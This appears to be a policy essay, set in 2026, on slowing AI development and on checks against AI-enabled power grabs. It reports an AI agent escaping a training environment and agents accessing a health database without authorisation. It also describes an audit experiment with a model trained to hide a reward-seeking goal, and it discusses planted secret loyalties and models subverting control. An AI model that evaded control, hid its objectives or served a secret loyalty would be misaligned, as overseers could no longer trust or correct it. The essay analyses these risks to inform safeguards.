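The best recent argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. If people now have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400, then it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of a catastrophe is below

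1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

The 1,400-year figure is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

The 97 percent figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, which is not the choice that most advocates of caution propose. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Bostrom's fuller models include progress in safety, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly to very capable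 AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Despite this arithmetic, delay does real harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still argues for slowing down.

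### Six weeks, or two to three days

By then many people inside the industry wanted the option of going slower. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

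On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and said no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

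The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. If the delay hardly slows their research, the company also sacrifices little of its lead. Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Reuters that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading.

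Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones:

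| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time. The estimates all rest on one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

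The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want to pause research as soon as possible and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July they had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car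 from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a hypothetical calculation. If its leaders think things will go well with 80 percent probability if Anthropic develops advanced AI first, and 60 percent if a rival does, they would expect stopping alone to lower humanity's chances by 20 points. But every company can make the same calculation about itself. If all of them do, they race, even if each believes that a slower pace for everyone would raise the chance to 90 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's own speed pushes the others to go faster. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but he concedes that a company in second place can also do this,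 though less strongly.

### A ceiling or a halt

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

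OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two systems with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do with tools and further training. The proposal also doesn't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

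On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists harm that AI agents have already done, including the attack in July and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers, including Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs conclude that the companies have no realistic plan for controlling what they build.

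The legal claims are narrower than the freeze the plaintiffs want. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition. They say the companies have endangered public health and interfered with other people's computers, and that their own groups have had to divert money from other work to deal with these threats. A judge could accept that a particular company caused particular damage and still refuse to freeze an industry. President Trump favours rapid development to stay ahead of China. An order against five American companies would not bind Chinese developers, whose best models are only months behind.

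### Who gains power from each pace

Accelerating progress favours whoever is already ahead. If AI made research ten times faster, a developer with a three-month lead would make 30 months' progress, at the old rate, before its nearest rival reached the point where the speed-up began. Such a sudden shift in power can lead to fighting.

Speed also leaves institutions less time to adapt, as Huntington would have expected. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, which is the length of one American presidential term. At that pace, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to systems that no longer matter.

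Caution distributes power too, and different kinds of caution do so differently:

| Rule | Effect on the leader's advantage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling for everyone | Shrinks, because rivals catch up while the leader waits | Whoever sets and measures the ceiling |
| Freeze on new training | Stays roughly as it was | Governments or courts |
| Licences for advanced AI | Grows against newcomers | The licensing body |
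| Single national project | Becomes a monopoly within the country | The government and the project's managers |

A $50 million safety test would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but a thousandth for one earning $50 billion. Large developers that profited from strict licences might, like the winners in Hellman's study, resist any later step to reopen the market.

This is why critics ask who is proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is likely to produce bad outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. He objects to the industry regulating itself. By contrast, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends rivalry between companies as a way to help prevent a concentration of power.

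On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company is "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

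In the essay he published twelve days later, Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer. The delay is a small piece of evidence for the first claim. It isn't evidence against the charge about power, because a careful company can still be dominant.

The signatories disagree about how fast AI should be developed. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much about speed can still object to one company deciding for everybody.

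Governments could take the decision away from companies by halting the race or by running it themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Because neither side trusts the other, the agreement would include inspections. People could still use today's AI. If the agreement held, it would keep any one company or country from gaining a decisive lead. It would also let two governments decide what everyone else may build, and a ruler who wanted to deny advanced chips to domestic rivals could use the inspectors' knowledge of who owns them.

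The other route is a single project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AI as capable as people. A single project could end the race between American companies and concentrate security in one place. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of Forethought, argued that such a project would probably speed up the race with China, and that removing rival developers would make it much easier for a few people to seize power.

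The Manhattan Project supports some of their worry. Soviet spies infiltrated it despite extreme secrecy. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing only after he became president. Yet the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and some of its scientists organised afterwards to campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress granted in 1946. A project in which AI did most of the research would have far fewer people to raise the alarm.

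## Checks that keep power open to challenge

Rulers have depended on thousands of people who could refuse orders because there was no other way to run a state. If AI provides another way, people who want to be able to remove their leaders will have to design new checks and put them in place before machines can do the work of soldiers and officials. Forethought makes detailed proposals in its analysis of AI-enabled coups, but each needs someone's agreement, often that of the people it would restrain.

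### Rules on legitimate use

Forethought calls for explicit rules against using AI to seize power. Under these rules, government AI should serve the legitimate functions of the state and never a political party, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. AI systems that help build other AI systems should refuse to plant secret loyalties in them, even though doing so may not be illegal in itself.

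A legislature can put such rules into law, which takes a long time but makes them hard to remove. A company can adopt or drop them more quickly, through its contracts with governments or its model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave.

Some developers already have rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider how people are gaining power, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

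The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, but the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. A military model would be the most worrying exception. A model may also help with a takeover without detecting it, because many of the steps look like ordinary lobbying or computer security work. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns across many sessions. It also suggests that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Because real plots are so rare, most of these alerts would probably be false alarms, set off by people such as novelists and students.

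Forethought expects contracts to hold up fairly well, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can punish the supplier, and one company's terms restrain it only if competitors insist on much the same ones. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

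### Approval by several people

Forethought proposes checks to stop a leader from using an automated army alone. Orders would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a judge could veto them. The legislature would have to write these checks into the chain of command, and the head of government would have to accept them.

Suppose there are five such officials. Each has a 20 percent chance of going along with an illegal order and a 90 percent chance of being available to approve a lawful one in an emergency.

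| Approvals needed | Chance that an illegal order goes through | Chance that an urgent lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Giving each of five officials full control is much more dangerous than giving it to one of them, because a plotter then needs only one of the five to cooperate. Requiring three of them to approve an order removes most of the danger and rarely delays a lawful one.

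These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If a president appoints all five and each has an 80 percent chance of approving an illegal order, the order will get at least three approvals 94 percent of the time. A president can also dismiss officials who refuse. In January 2025 Donald Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal departments. Eight of them sued. Eight months after the firings, a judge ruled that the firings were unlawful but did not give the inspectors their jobs back. The people who approve orders to an automated army would therefore need to be appointed by different institutions and have protection from dismissal that works within days.

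### Coup-proofing in reverse

Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing armed force among groups that distrust one another. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes the methods used in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies to watch the army and each other. The second army only had to be strong enough near the capital to stop a quick takeover, even if it could not defeat the regular army.

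In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Erica De Bruin (2020) used data on security forces in 110 countries to test how well rival security forces protect rulers from coups. Coups were more likely to fail where presidential guards, militarised police or militias balanced the army. Some of these forces had their own reasons to resist, and plotters found it harder to coordinate. But setting up a new rival force angered soldiers and could provoke a coup attempt. It also made a coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

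The same division of force could protect institutions if each part answered to a different institution and the president's relatives ran none of them. A parliament might control the machines that guard its own building, the courts and the main broadcasters, and buy them from a company that does not supply the army. Forethought similarly recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers, so that one secret loyalty can't spread through all their equipment.

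De Bruin's findings suggest setting up such a force in quiet times, when generals have less reason to think it is aimed at them. The findings also give reason to worry that two automated forces might fight each other. Using separate suppliers gives less protection than it seems to if both built their systems on the same underlying model, since a single flaw could then affect both. A country facing a foreign enemy will also be tempted to put all its forces under one command.

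### Machines that refuse illegal orders

An automated soldier could also refuse an illegal order on its own. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it would break the law for whoever it works for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines the proposal, the law has always assumed that human agents have their own duty to obey it and can be held accountable. A bodyguard who beats someone up on his employer's orders can go to prison, but an AI agent can't, so its developers have to train it to refuse such orders.

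O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before governments give AI agents any public power, they should check whether the agents obey the law, even when someone tells them not to. Legislatures could require this check for every agent the state buys. Developers would have to train their agents to obey the law and let them be tested.

During a coup, an AI that follows the law may struggle to tell whom to obey, because both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. When Colonel Randrianirina took power in Madagascar in October 2025, the constitutional court invited him to act as head of state the same day, so such an AI might have obeyed him. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people can also fail when machines act on a much larger scale. The rules that probably allow a police officer to recognise a face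 in a crowd could also allow a system to recognise every face in the country, which could end anonymous protest. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to software.

A more basic objection to law-following machines is that an autocrat writes the law. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people who tried to escape, and a law-following robot on the Berlin Wall would have fired. Such machines would also refuse to join an illegal uprising, however just. The Romanian soldiers who changed sides in 1989 were disobeying orders that the state considered lawful.

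The best reply is that the proposal protects a country that still has independent lawmakers and judges. A president there who wants to use force illegally would first have to change the law, which takes votes and happens in public. That gives opponents time to organise, which they wouldn't have if the president could secretly give orders to an obedient army. The proposal doesn't protect people who already live under a dictator. For them, machines that reliably enforced every law might be worse than human police, who sometimes ignore violations. Developers could add a few absolute limits, such as never firing on unarmed crowds, but then a company would be deciding which of a country's laws its machines obey.

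### Audits for secret loyalties

An AI system's stated commitment to obey the law is no safeguard if the system secretly serves someone else. Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine models for hidden objectives, and an experiment has shown that this can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded it and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had only the access an ordinary customer has, did not.

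Auditors therefore need much more than a chance to talk to the model. Forethought's list includes the model's internal workings, the training data, and the training code and its change history. Forethought also recommends that different teams control different stages of development. A company can take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from all the numbers inside it, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. This check would not reveal a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

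The company, including any executives the audit might catch, has to agree to all this. The three successes out of four are also weak evidence that an audit would expose a real plot. The teams in the experiment had reason to suspect the model, and a plotter with better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty more carefully. A clean audit makes a secret loyalty less likely but doesn't rule it out.

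### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and opposition parties

If only the president's office or one company can use the best AI, everyone else will be slower to notice a plot to seize power and worse at resisting it. With equally good AI, a court could examine a 900-page emergency decree overnight, and an opposition party could find the clause that puts the police under the president's control.

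Forethought recommends giving different groups access to different AI capabilities. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. Where that is too risky, it should still be available to auditors, company employees, foreign governments and all political parties. People who protect critical computer systems should get powerful hacking tools before anyone else. A company's employees and auditors should have access to AI research tools, so that they have the means to detect any loyalty someone plants in an AI system. Military capabilities should stay within government, with several public bodies overseeing them.

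Critics can fairly object that wide access also arms attackers. If each of 100 trusted users has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking or misusing a dangerous tool in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With 10,000 users, at least one leak or misuse is almost certain.

Supporters of sharing reply that restricting a tool to one person or office is also dangerous, because nobody else could resist its misuse. They favour limited sharing, and argue that giving access to a few dozen legislators and judges, with several parties monitoring what they do, would add little to the risk of a leak. They also argue that giving defenders a head start lets them repair weaknesses before attackers find them. These replies are convincing for legal analysis and strategy, and fairly good for hacking tools. They are weak for biological weapons, because a defence such as a vaccine may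 take much longer to produce than the attack.

A company friendly to the government could also secretly give opposition parties a slightly worse model, or read their questions. Parties could protect themselves by using two competing suppliers, or by running a downloadable model on their own computers, though it would be a few months behind the best models.

### What exists in December 2026

Most of the checks now in place deal with accidents and misuse by outsiders:

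| Check | Main purpose | Use against a power grab |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Assessing risks from its models and practices | Some, because they may see one company pulling far ahead |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Finding models that deceive people or resist control | Some, because similar tests might expose a secret loyalty |
| White House accord | Safety controls inside companies | Little so far |
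| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | Little, except through whistleblowers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits of large developers | Little, unless auditors look for hidden loyalties |
| Developers' rules on illegitimate power | Stopping models from helping with a takeover, among other things | Direct, but each company enforces its own rules |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person team from METR would have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information, and METR may comment publicly on the removals.

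In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which bears directly on whether one company could gain a decisive lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check those conclusions and have to trust METR. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

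Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. The programme that followed is narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or the team can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
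- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. A few executives could have exclusive access to these internal models, so this restriction matters more for power concentration than for ordinary product safety.

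Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by MPR News, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz seems fair in judging that the company chose credible partners but fell short of Altman's promise.

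A deeper gap is that the assessors are looking for AI that covertly works against its developers, the subject of Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A model with a loyalty planted by the chief executive would instead be working for one of its developers. The same access to training records could expose that loyalty, but only if someone checked for it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its signatories call it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have since accepted deadlines.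 By 31 December each must set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

State laws have more force. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, if those employees work on serious safety risks. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a crime that an AI system commits on its own, or a model that escapes control. The law would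 protect an employee who reported a secret loyalty only if they could connect it to harm of that kind. Older laws protect people who report crimes, but planting a secret loyalty may not be a crime.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which is a long wait given how fast AI is developing.

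### When the overseer is the danger

Many of these checks rely on the government to restrain companies, yet nonplus attributes more than half of the risk of an extreme takeover to heads of government. A government that inspects AI companies learns what their best systems can do and may also gain the means to demand them. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, is also the director of national intelligence. The task force's deadlines bind companies but not the president. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

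Forethought proposes spreading oversight across institutions that a president does not control. Legislatures should hire their own technical experts, and members of all major parties should see information about the most capable systems. State governments can also provide independent oversight, at least while the federal government lets them regulate AI. Leading the Future campaigns for a single set of national rules, which would be simpler for developers but could end the states' oversight role.

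A leader set on taking power could still dismantle many of these protections. Forethought thinks they are worth having anyway, partly because many would-be autocrats act only when they see an easy opening. It also argues that even powerful people should want strong checks while they don't know who will be in a position to seize control. This is a good argument for acting early, but a president or company that had already pulled ahead would have much less reason to accept it. Checks adopted before then are more likely to survive if they interfere little with people's work. For example, an ambitious chief executive would struggle to justify abolishing a security rule that adds only ten minutes to a researcher's day.
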